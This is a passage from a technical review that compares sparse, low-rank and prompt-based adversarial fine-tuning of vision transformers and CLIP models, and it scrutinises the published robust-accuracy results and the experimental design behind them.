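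The first argument for this selection is that the gradient is spread unevenly across the weights. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights received 67.7% of the total gradient, so a weight in this group received on average about 40 times as much as one outside it. The share was 61.88% on CIFAR-100 and 63.59% on TinyImageNet. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it was 43.15%.

Gradients are also concentrated in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the components accounted for 99% of the gradient norm when they fine-tuned a language model. The gradient was more even when the same network was trained from random weights. A norm usually gives large entries more weight than a plain sum does, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the results suggest that a concentrated gradient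 mostly reflects pretraining, and it doesn't show that robustness is located in a few weights.

The set of selected weights is also fairly stable across attacks. In the paper, repeating the selection with PGD-20, PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack gave sets, any two of which shared 82.82% to 92.42% of their weights.

### Zeroing the selected weights, and training others

Two experiments test whether the selected weights matter more than others. One sets 5% of a trained network's weights to zero and tests it again without further training. The other trains a new network in which only the chosen 5% can change. The table gives clean accuracy first and PGD-20 accuracy second, for ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

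| Chosen 5% of weights | Zeroed after full fine-tuning | Zeroed after SAFT | Only these trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 / 43.60 | 82.55 / 44.41 | – |
| Largest adversarial gradients | 29.82 / 3.70 | 30.60 / 6.23 | 82.55 / 44.41 |
| Largest clean gradients | – | – | 54.33 / 25.36 |
| Largest weights | – | 62.69 / 18.75 | 38.32 / 22.18 |
| Random | 81.83 / 39.48 | 76.41 / 39.86 | 52.32 / 11.92 |

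Zeroing the weights with the largest adversarial gradients almost destroyed robustness, while zeroing a random 5% of the fully fine-tuned network lowered robust accuracy by about four points. Zeroing the high-gradient weights also reduced clean accuracy to about 30%, so these weights matter for classification in general. *Sparse Fine-Tuning* emphasizes that robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy. The same happened when the largest weights were removed from the SAFT model, which lowered clean accuracy by 24% and PGD-20 accuracy by 58%. A damaged network probably classifies many images correctly by only a small margin, so even a weak attack can change its prediction.

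Setting a weight to zero removes its pretrained value as well as the change made by adversarial training. Resetting the selected weights of the fully fine-tuned network to their pretrained values would be more informative. If robustness then disappeared while clean accuracy stayed high, the changes to these weights would be the source of the network's robustness.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. All four runs had the same number of trained weights, the same schedule and the same random seed, and the selection by adversarial gradients scored 19 points higher than the next best under PGD-20. It shares only 5.27% of its weights with the selection by weight size, about what chance would give. This is a little surprising, because *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found that large gradients tend to fall on small weights in ordinary fine-tuning, for both vision and language,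 which should have put the overlap below chance.

However, equal learning rates may have put the other selections at a disadvantage. To first order, one gradient step on a set $S$ of weights lowers the loss by

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2 ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. A random 5% of the weights has on average 5% of the full sum. If the gradient for one batch is spread like the accumulated one, the top 5% has at least 67.7% of it, because squaring favours large entries. The random selection would then begin to learn at least 13 times more slowly. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) observed this problem in language models. Training a random subset of weights worked about as well as established methods, but the best learning rate rose as the subset became smaller.

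Slow learning doesn't fully explain the poor results, though. A network that had hardly changed would have kept a clean accuracy near the pretrained 96.26%, but the one trained on randomly selected weights fell to 52.32%, so it evidently changed a lot without becoming robust. Only a search over learning rates for each selection would show how much of the 19-point lead comes from choosing better weights.

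Selection by clean gradients may have another weakness. A network that already classifies 96% of the clean images correctly has small gradients on most of them, so a few difficult images could largely determine the ranking.

### The selection changes during training

Recalculating SAFT's scores later in training selects a rather different set of weights. The overlap with the original selection was 95.65% after the first epoch, 55.73% at epoch 10 and 57.58% at the end. At epoch 10, the fixed mask therefore froze almost half of the weights that a new ranking would have selected.

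SAFT worked well despite this, which the paper attributes to a much smaller core of weights that is in the mask from the start. Training only the top 1% of weights supports this idea, as it reached 43.71% under PGD-20, just 0.70 points less than training 5%. But selecting weights by clean gradients reached only 25.36%, even though 30.94% of the selected weights are also in SAFT's mask. This overlap is larger than the top 1%, which makes up a fifth of the mask. If there is a core, the shared weights must miss much of it, but the paper doesn't report how many of the top 1% they include.

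SAFT might improve if it updated the mask during training, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning* mentions as an untested possibility. Gopal and colleagues reselected whole layers during training on a ViT-S and gained almost four points over keeping the first selection.

### DoRA and the learning rate

*Sparse Fine-Tuning* also uses DoRA to argue that LoRA's low rank limits its robustness. Under AutoAttack, DoRA was 1.66 points more robust than LoRA but 1.32 points less robust than SAFT. DoRA's update to the direction of the weights has the same rank limit as LoRA, so *Sparse Fine-Tuning* concludes that this limit must restrict the robustness of both methods.

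But DoRA's total change to a weight matrix does not have a rank limit of 32. DoRA computes

$$W' = (W + BA)\,D,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each column of $W + BA$ a trained length. The total change is then

$$W' - W = W(D - I) + BAD .$$

The second term has at most rank 32, but the first can have full rank. Some code rescales the rows instead, which has the same effect on the rank. DoRA's update is therefore not limited to low rank, and with about 74,000 extra parameters it closes about two thirds of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. This could mean that rank matters, but it could equally support the normalization explanation, because rescaling the columns of $W$ has exactly the same effect as changing the preceding normalization scales.

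A single training run at one learning rate is weak evidence either way. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, on language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. When each method had a suitable learning rate, all ten came within one or two per cent of each other. In one set of runs on mathematical problems, the best and worst methods differed by 0.84 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also checked 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Their experiments used clean text, so the choice of variant might matter more for robust accuracy.

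*Sparse Fine-Tuning* used a single learning rate, which may have caused LoRA's collapse on TinyImageNet and may have affected these results too. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA typically needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than full fine-tuning does. SAFT changes the backbone's weights directly, so a rate suited to full fine-tuning probably suits it better than it suits LoRA or DoRA. LoRA and DoRA may therefore have done worse partly because they were poorly tuned.

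### Does full fine-tuning overfit?

SAFT was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning on ViT-B, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning* attributes the difference to robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The robust accuracy of their convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Stopping training early avoided the drop in accuracy.

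Restricting weight updates to a few directions can also prevent overfitting. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) first ran ordinary adversarial training and saved the weights at regular intervals, before overfitting began. From these checkpoints they calculated a small number of directions in which the weights had mainly moved. They then restarted training from the beginning and projected every gradient onto those directions. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and final robust accuracy under PGD-20 shrank from 8.17 points to 0.48, and final robust accuracy rose from 42.92% to 52.31%.

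It is less clear that the fully fine-tuned ViT-B in *Sparse Fine-Tuning* overfitted. It was trained for 40 epochs, and the learning rate dropped only at epochs 35 and 38, which left little time for the decline that Rice and colleagues describe. Rice and colleagues also found that changing the size of the network didn't prevent overfitting, so training fewer weights may not help by itself. When Mo and colleagues trained a ViT-B for 80 epochs instead of 40, they saw no benefit and possibly some harm, which suggests that vision transformers can also overfit when trained for longer.

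The baseline also seems to have a larger problem than overfitting. With a similar 40-epoch schedule and only simple data augmentation, Mo and colleagues reached 85.53% clean accuracy and 48.33% under AutoAttack. The baseline in *Sparse Fine-Tuning* had almost the same clean accuracy but was seven points less robust. One possible cause is gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Mo and colleagues found it essential for training a ViT-B at their learning rate, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning* doesn't mention it. Because the baseline is weak, SAFT's small lead over it is little evidence for the method.

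Tests on other images offer better support for overfitting. These are accuracies under PGD-20 for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.60 | 41.58 | 44.41 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set | 25.05 | 27.10 | 28.20 |
| CINIC-10, images taken from ImageNet | 22.54 | 23.32 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-10-C, heavily corrupted images | 25.21 | 26.79 | 27.86 |

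At rank 32, LoRA was two points less robust than full fine-tuning on the original CIFAR-10 test set but more robust on the other three. Part of the advantage of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 therefore seems specific to that dataset. The fully fine-tuned network was still more accurate on unattacked images, with 72.80% on CIFAR-10.1 compared with LoRA's 66.50%. The paper doesn't report AutoAttack results for these tests. On corrupted TinyImageNet images, LoRA still did worse, at 0.88% compared with 2.57%, as expected after its collapse on that dataset.

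Fitting the attacked training images closely is not necessarily harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves for a simplified vision transformer that the loss on attacked training images can fall almost to zero while the error on attacked test images stays small, if the perturbations are small enough relative to the signal in the data. Showing that overfitting harms the ViT-B would require measuring its robust accuracy on held-out images after every epoch.

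### Sparse or low-rank?

*Sparse Fine-Tuning* concludes that the weight changes needed for robustness are "sparse rather than low-rank", but an update can be both. Five per cent of a 768 × 768 matrix is about 29,500 entries. An update to that many entries almost certainly has full rank if they are scattered at random, but if they all lie in 39 columns, its rank is at most 39, close to that of the LoRA modules in the comparison.

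The second pattern is somewhat plausible. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products $u x^\top$, where $x$ is a token entering the layer and $u$ is the gradient at the layer's output for that token. An entry is large when both its input feature and its output gradient are large, so if a few input features dominate, the selected weights could be concentrated in a few columns. The paper reports neither the positions of the selected weights within each matrix nor the rank of the trained update.

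Li and colleagues' results complicate the conclusion further, because their updates are neither sparse nor necessarily low-rank. In their experiments with single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, it was enough to train along 80 directions, each of which specifies a change to every weight in the network. Robust training may therefore need very few degrees of freedom if they are the right ones. But Li and colleagues had to adversarially train all the weights for a period to find these directions, and their networks were convolutional.

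One could measure the required rank without training any modules. The starting point would be the difference between the fully fine-tuned and the pretrained weights, $\Delta W$, for each matrix. Singular value decomposition gives the closest matrix of any chosen rank $r$, so one could add only that part to the pretrained weights and run AutoAttack:

$$W_r = W + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

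Here $\sigma_i$ are the largest singular values of $\Delta W$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. If truncating to $r = 32$ kept nearly all the robustness, rank could not be the main reason for LoRA's gap. A large loss of robustness would be harder to interpret, since LoRA might find a good low-rank solution that differs from the truncated one. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *Sparse Fine-Tuning* reports this test. The existing evidence on rank is indirect. For example, doubling FullLoRA's rank from 32 to 64 gained only 0.18 points.

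There is little theory on what rank a weight update needs for adversarial training, and the closest results do not address it directly. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that adversarial perturbations have a low-rank structure. This does not show that a low-rank weight update is enough, because the perturbations are changes to the pixels, while a single weight update has to work for all images and all their perturbations. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) proves, under smoothness and concavity assumptions, that adversarial training of LoRA modules converges to a stationary point. The model at that point could still be much less robust than one trained by updating all the weights.

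*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) studies how rank affects robustness to attackers who tamper with the training data. A low rank made models more vulnerable to poisoned data that lowers overall performance, while a high rank made them more vulnerable to backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants during training.

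## Experiments on image-text models such as CLIP

CLIP has no classification head with a fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder, often a ViT-B, and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that matching pairs get similar vectors. To classify an image, a program writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns it into a vector $t_k$. If $z$ is the vector of the image, the probability of class $k$ is

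$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, t_k)/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, t_j)/\gamma)},$$

where $\gamma$, the temperature, is a small constant. The text vectors do the work of a head, and writing new sentences gives the model new classes without any training, which is known as zero-shot classification. CLIP's temperature is about 0.01, so a lead of 0.02 in cosine similarity already means odds of about seven to one. An attacker therefore only has to turn the image vector slightly.

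Researchers who use CLIP's image encoder as the backbone often train on only 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class (the number of "shots"), and many test on datasets or classes that were not in the training data. They also use smaller radii, mostly between 1/255 and 4/255, and the choice of radius greatly affects accuracy. One adversarially trained CLIP encoder classified 55.16% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack and 38.49% under attack at 1/255. Its counterpart for 4/255 classified 39.63% correctly without an attack and 10.28% under attack.

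### Visual prompts against full fine-tuning

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives an early comparison of visual prompts with full fine-tuning. Its training loss, TeCoA, pulls the vector of an attacked image towards the text vector of its correct class and away from those of the other classes. In the notation above, TeCoA is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x')$ with the text vectors in place of a trained head.

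Mao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was more robust than visual prompts when the loss used text guidance, but the order reversed without it. A likely reason is that zero-shot classification works only while image vectors stay aligned with text vectors. A loss that ignores the text can destroy this alignment, and full fine-tuning can do more damage than a few prompts. Their approach raised robust accuracy over the original CLIP by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in training.

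The full fine-tuning in this comparison could probably have been stronger. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original training used two PGD steps at 1/255 and ten epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent, but ten PGD steps and two epochs of AdamW work better. *Robust CLIP* (2024) retrained a ViT-B/32 with the TeCoA loss and clearly beat the original model on ImageNet and the zero-shot datasets. Better settings might have helped the prompts too, so it's uncertain how the comparison would change.

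A second direct comparison also favours full fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) tested one method that trains text prompts and another that trains visual prompts. Both made CLIP more robust, but less so than TeCoA fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning the encoder has remained a common approach, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) builds on it, replacing TeCoA's fixed sentence with richer class descriptions.

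Fine-tuning on one dataset lowers performance on others, though. *Robust CLIP* also proposes FARE, which fine-tunes the image encoder without labels or text. FARE did worse than TeCoA on ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA had used in training. On other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy stayed close to that of the original CLIP, but it was slightly less robust than TeCoA. Full fine-tuning can therefore preserve much of CLIP's general ability with a suitable loss, which weakens one argument for freezing the backbone.

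### AdvCLIP-LoRA

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* starts from the ordinary, non-robust CLIP and puts LoRA modules of rank 2 on the weight matrices of both encoders. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, alternates between a perturbation $\delta$ and the modules. Let $\bar{L}(\delta)$ be the average loss over the $M$ images of a batch when the same $\delta$ is added to each of them. With step size $\eta$, each iteration first computes

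$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \eta\, \nabla \bar{L}(\delta)\big)$$

and then takes an ordinary gradient step on $A$ and $B$ with the new $\delta$ added to the images.

As written, this is not standard adversarial training, because all the images in a batch share one perturbation and the next batch inherits it. PGD training finds a separate perturbation for each image, which is a stronger attack:

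$$\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{M}\sum_i L(x_i + \delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L(x_i + \delta_i).$$

A network can have a low loss on the left-hand side and still fail when an attacker perturbs each image individually. The experiments depart from the algorithm in several ways, such as updating $\delta$ up to ten times per batch, so the code may also handle the sharing differently.

The paper proves that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$, after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof needs these assumptions:

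- The loss is smooth, and its gradients on random batches are unbiased and bounded in size.
- The matrices $A$ and $B$ stay bounded during training.
- The set of permitted perturbations is convex and bounded.
- The loss is strongly concave in $\delta$, so it curves downward in every direction and has a single peak.

The last assumption, strong concavity, is hard to accept, so the theorem has little relevance to actual networks. Even for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels, cross-entropy is a convex function of the perturbation, meaning that it never curves downward. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts of PGD end at similar losses, but this is a much weaker property than strong concavity.

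These results are for a CLIP ViT-B/16, with clean accuracy first and PGD-20 accuracy second. AdvCLIP-LoRA updated the perturbation ten times per batch. The radius was 10 in training and 2 in the PGD attack, presumably in units of 1/255.

| Dataset | LoRA on clean images, 16 shots | AdvCLIP-LoRA, 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.41 / 5.51 | 42.88 / 22.38 | 65.93 / 45.07 | 67.00 / 57.56 |
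| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.31 / 31.05 | 77.51 / 40.76 | 95.03 / 89.36 | 96.09 / 91.98 |
| DTD (textures) | 72.40 / 9.30 | 42.12 / 6.14 | 59.60 / 44.48 | 68.28 / 58.69 |
| Food101 | 84.32 / 2.45 | 64.52 / 34.47 | 82.56 / 65.41 | 82.75 / 62.17 |

Adversarial training with one image per class lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 27 points compared with one-shot LoRA on clean images, and it gave almost no robustness on DTD. With 16 images per class, clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 6.4 points. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, increasing the number of perturbation updates per batch from one to ten raised robust accuracy from 30.24% to 57.56% but lowered clean accuracy by five points.

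The robust accuracies look too high for such small modules. On Caltech101, the attack lowered accuracy by only four points, even though the backbone had no prior adversarial training and the modules have rank 2. The results under FGSM, a single-step attack, add to the doubt. On Food101 with 16 shots, increasing the number of perturbation updates from four to six raised FGSM accuracy from 32.68% to 66.18%, while PGD accuracy rose by only seven points and clean accuracy hardly changed. This jump suggests either a change in the test settings or a misleading gradient. On Caltech101, FGSM with a radius of 10 did less damage than PGD with a radius of 2. AutoAttack would help resolve this, but the main experiments include neither AutoAttack nor full adversarial fine-tuning.

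### DAC-LoRA and the strength of the training attack

Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, also trains LoRA modules in both encoders of an ordinary CLIP, but gives each image its own PGD perturbation and makes the attack stronger as training proceeds. The method measures how much an attack has left undone with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the current image $x$, and $x^0$ for the clean image,

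$$c(x) = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x - x^0, g \rangle .$$

The quantity $c$ is the further increase in loss possible within the radius, as estimated from the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the gradient is (3, −1) and the radius is 2. Before the attack, $c$ is 2 × 4 = 8. If the gradient stays the same, moving the first value up by 2 reduces $c$ to 2, and then moving the second down by 2 reduces it to 0. PGD stops as soon as $c$ falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.1 and declines steadily to zero, so attacks take few steps at first and many later.

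A weakness of the measure is that $c$ is also small when the gradient is small. If the network classifies an image with high confidence, $c$ can fall below the threshold before the attack has changed any pixels. DAC-LoRA would then leave that image nearly unattacked until late in training, even if a strong attack could change its predicted class.

The loss adds the cross-entropy on the attacked image to a penalty for differences between its features and those of the clean image. Umrajkar compares the result with PGD-LoRA, which trains against a PGD attack of fixed strength. The table shows four-shot results for ViT-B/16, again with clean accuracy first and PGD-20 accuracy second:

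| Dataset | LoRA on clean images | PGD-LoRA | DAC-LoRA | AdvCLIP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 95.16 / 29.19 | 82.60 / 61.01 | 94.20 / 72.86 | 95.03 / 89.36 |
| DTD | 63.73 / 6.68 | 37.59 / 19.50 | 55.20 / 31.44 | 59.60 / 44.48 |
| Oxford Pets | 80.99 / 10.08 | 4.80 / 3.24 | 81.98 / 44.45 | 91.22 / 82.02 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 80.44 / 4.00 | 1.14 / 1.14 | 71.85 / 37.75 | 76.60 / 58.53 |

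The test radius is probably 2/255. *DAC-LoRA* gives it as 8/255 for its main comparison, but lists the same DAC-LoRA figures under 2/255 in another table. The figures for LoRA on clean images also match those in the AdvCLIP-LoRA study exactly, except for clean accuracy on Oxford Pets. That study used a PGD radius of 2.

PGD-LoRA ended at chance level on UCF101 and close to chance on Oxford Pets. Umrajkar concludes that a gradual increase in attack strength is crucial for stable training. But Yuan and colleagues trained LoRA on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD from the first batch without such a collapse, so a fixed attack can't be the whole cause. The learning rate, the small number of images or the loss could each have contributed. The paper doesn't give the radius at which PGD-LoRA trained. If it was 8/255, while DAC-LoRA trained at 2/255, the comparison would mainly show the effect of the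 radius.

AdvCLIP-LoRA appears 13 to 38 points more robust than DAC-LoRA here, although its training attack is weaker in principle. This is another reason to distrust AdvCLIP-LoRA's figures, or at least to want both models tested with the same code.

Training DAC-LoRA on 16 images per class instead of 4 raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 7 to 10 points at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but lowered it on all four datasets, by up to six points, at 8/255. This may be because the training length was fixed at 500 batches of 128 images. On UCF101, that gives about 158 passes through the data with 4 images per class but only 40 with 16, which may be too few for the harder attack. Umrajkar presents the work as a proof of concept and did not run full fine-tuning.

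*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdvLoRA, which changes the starting values of the low-rank matrices rather than changing the attack.

### Prompts in both encoders

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, trained prompts in the first nine layers of both the image and text encoders. Unlike the LoRA studies, they started from a ViT-B/32 already adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA. They trained their method, CAPT, with PGD-3 and tested it with PGD-100, both at 1/255 or 4/255.

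The CAPT loss adds two penalties to the cross-entropy on the clean image. The first penalises differences between the model's predictions for the attacked and the clean image, as in TRADES. The second penalises differences between the model's prediction for the attacked image and the clean-image prediction of a frozen CLIP without the prompts, which should limit overfitting to the few training images. A per-image weight is supposed to favour whichever of the two models is more reliable on that image. The printed formula does the opposite, since the frozen model's share grows with its error, but this may be a mistake in notation.

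These results use 16 images per class and give clean accuracy first, then PGD-100 accuracy. The pixel prompts and text prompts come from earlier methods.

| What training changes | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Stanford Cars, 1/255 | Stanford Cars, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 55.16 / 38.49 | 39.63 / 10.28 | 25.31 / 12.30 | 10.33 / 0.92 |
| Pixels added to the image | 55.25 / 38.77 | 39.61 / 11.18 | 30.99 / 18.67 | 11.51 / 1.52 |
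| Text prompts | 58.02 / 40.83 | 40.78 / 12.17 | 60.23 / 36.87 | 32.98 / 7.82 |
| A linear head | 52.42 / 39.12 | 31.92 / 12.90 | 62.12 / 43.63 | 34.27 / 11.09 |
| Prompts in both encoders (CAPT) | 64.34 / 38.93 | 60.98 / 21.73 | 77.02 / 51.37 | 74.59 / 26.17 |

CAPT is far ahead at 4/255 but less consistently ahead at 1/255, where text prompts alone were more robust on ImageNet, Caltech101 and Oxford Pets. Training prompts on too few images can evidently undo part of the robustness that a backbone already has. With one image per class, CAPT lowered robust accuracy at 1/255 from the backbone's original 38.49% to 29.87% on ImageNet, and from 58.63% to 41.53% on Oxford Pets.

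For a fixed list of classes, training text prompts alone only moves the vectors $t_k$, so it is a restricted way of training the head and leaves the image vector $z$ as vulnerable as before. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that a single learned word raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 8.5 points on average, but its set-up included a TeCoA-trained encoder, which Yang and colleagues also used. Hua and colleagues found that training only the head of a non-robust network gave very little robustness, and the same should be true of training text prompts on an ordinary CLIP.

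CAPT also uses a different loss from the text-prompt method, so the rest of its lead cannot be credited to the visual prompts alone. An ablation on Stanford Cars used CAPT's prompts throughout and compared the complete CAPT loss with the text-prompt method's loss, which is plain cross-entropy on attacked images. The complete CAPT loss raised clean accuracy from 44.35% to 76.07%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, from 36.70% to 35.65%.

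The table does not give the radius used in this ablation, so it is unclear whether the visual prompts improved robustness. Text prompts alone reached 36.87% at 1/255 and 7.82% at 4/255. If the ablation used 1/255, the visual prompts added no robustness, and if it used 4/255, they added nearly 29 points. The complete method's 35.65% does not reveal the radius, because it lies between CAPT's main results of 51.37% at 1/255 and 26.17% at 4/255. A run with only visual prompts and the same loss would separate the two contributions.

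*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) also trains prompts for both images and text. It argues that earlier adversarial visual prompts, such as those of Mao and colleagues, learn robust features poorly when training images are scarce. Its loss balances the relation between clean and attacked features across the two encoders. According to the AdvCLIP-LoRA paper, this method and text-only prompting lose clean accuracy, sometimes falling below CLIP without further training. As with CAPT, the benefit of the joint method can't be attributed to the visual prompts alone.

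### Transfer to other datasets and unseen classes

A robust CLIP that accepts any list of classes is more useful than a robust classifier for 37 breeds of pet. Yang and colleagues tested part of this generality by training on 16 images per ImageNet class and evaluating on three datasets with the same classes but different images. At 4/255, CAPT reached 17.04% robust accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, 15.67% on sketches and 13.38% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings. The backbone without further training reached 7.49%, 7.21% and 5.80%. The penalty that involves the frozen CLIP accounted for 2.96 points of the ImageNet-V2 result and about one point or less of each of the other two.

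Unseen classes are a harder test because the training images can't show the model where the boundaries between them lie. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* trains on some of a dataset's classes, evaluates on the others, and reports better results than earlier adversarial prompts across 11 datasets. It also reports that 16 images per ImageNet class, about 1% of the data, were enough for zero-shot robustness comparable to that of earlier methods.

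*TAPT* (2024) needs no labelled training images because it tunes text and visual prompts anew for each test image. It reports a gain of at least 48.9 points over the original CLIP under AutoAttack. The prompts depend on the attacked image, so, as with ADAPT's baselines, this gain is meaningful only if the attack is also computed through the prompt tuning.

### Can the gap be compared with that of ordinary classifiers?

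In ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, large LoRA modules usually scored one to three points lower than full adversarial fine-tuning. No comparable figure exists for CLIP. Mao and colleagues and *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* both compared full fine-tuning with prompts, not with LoRA. Full fine-tuning did better whenever the loss used the text, but prompts were also the weakest modules in ordinary classifiers.

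Neither the LoRA studies nor CAPT report results for full fine-tuning on the same few images. Comparing small modules with full fine-tuning is even harder for CAPT because its backbone has already undergone full adversarial fine-tuning. CAPT's prompts add to that training instead of replacing it, so improving on the backbone without prompt tuning does not show that small modules can match full fine-tuning from an ordinary CLIP.

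The gap may be smaller with so few images, or even reverse. Sixteen images for each of the 37 classes in Oxford Pets make only 592, and a network with all its weights trainable could easily overfit to them. Freezing the backbone might also protect the alignment between images and text that unseen classes depend on. However, an ordinary CLIP has to acquire all its robustness during this short training, and rank-2 modules may be too small for that.

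Measuring the gap would take one experiment that uses the same CLIP model, the same images, and the TeCoA loss throughout. Researchers would separately train all the image encoder's weights, LoRA modules in the encoder, and prompts in each of its layers, choosing a learning rate for each method. They would then run AutoAttack at 1/255 and 4/255 on both the trained classes and unseen ones. Existing results don't establish whether freezing CLIP's backbone reduces robustness more or less than freezing an ordinary classifier's backbone.
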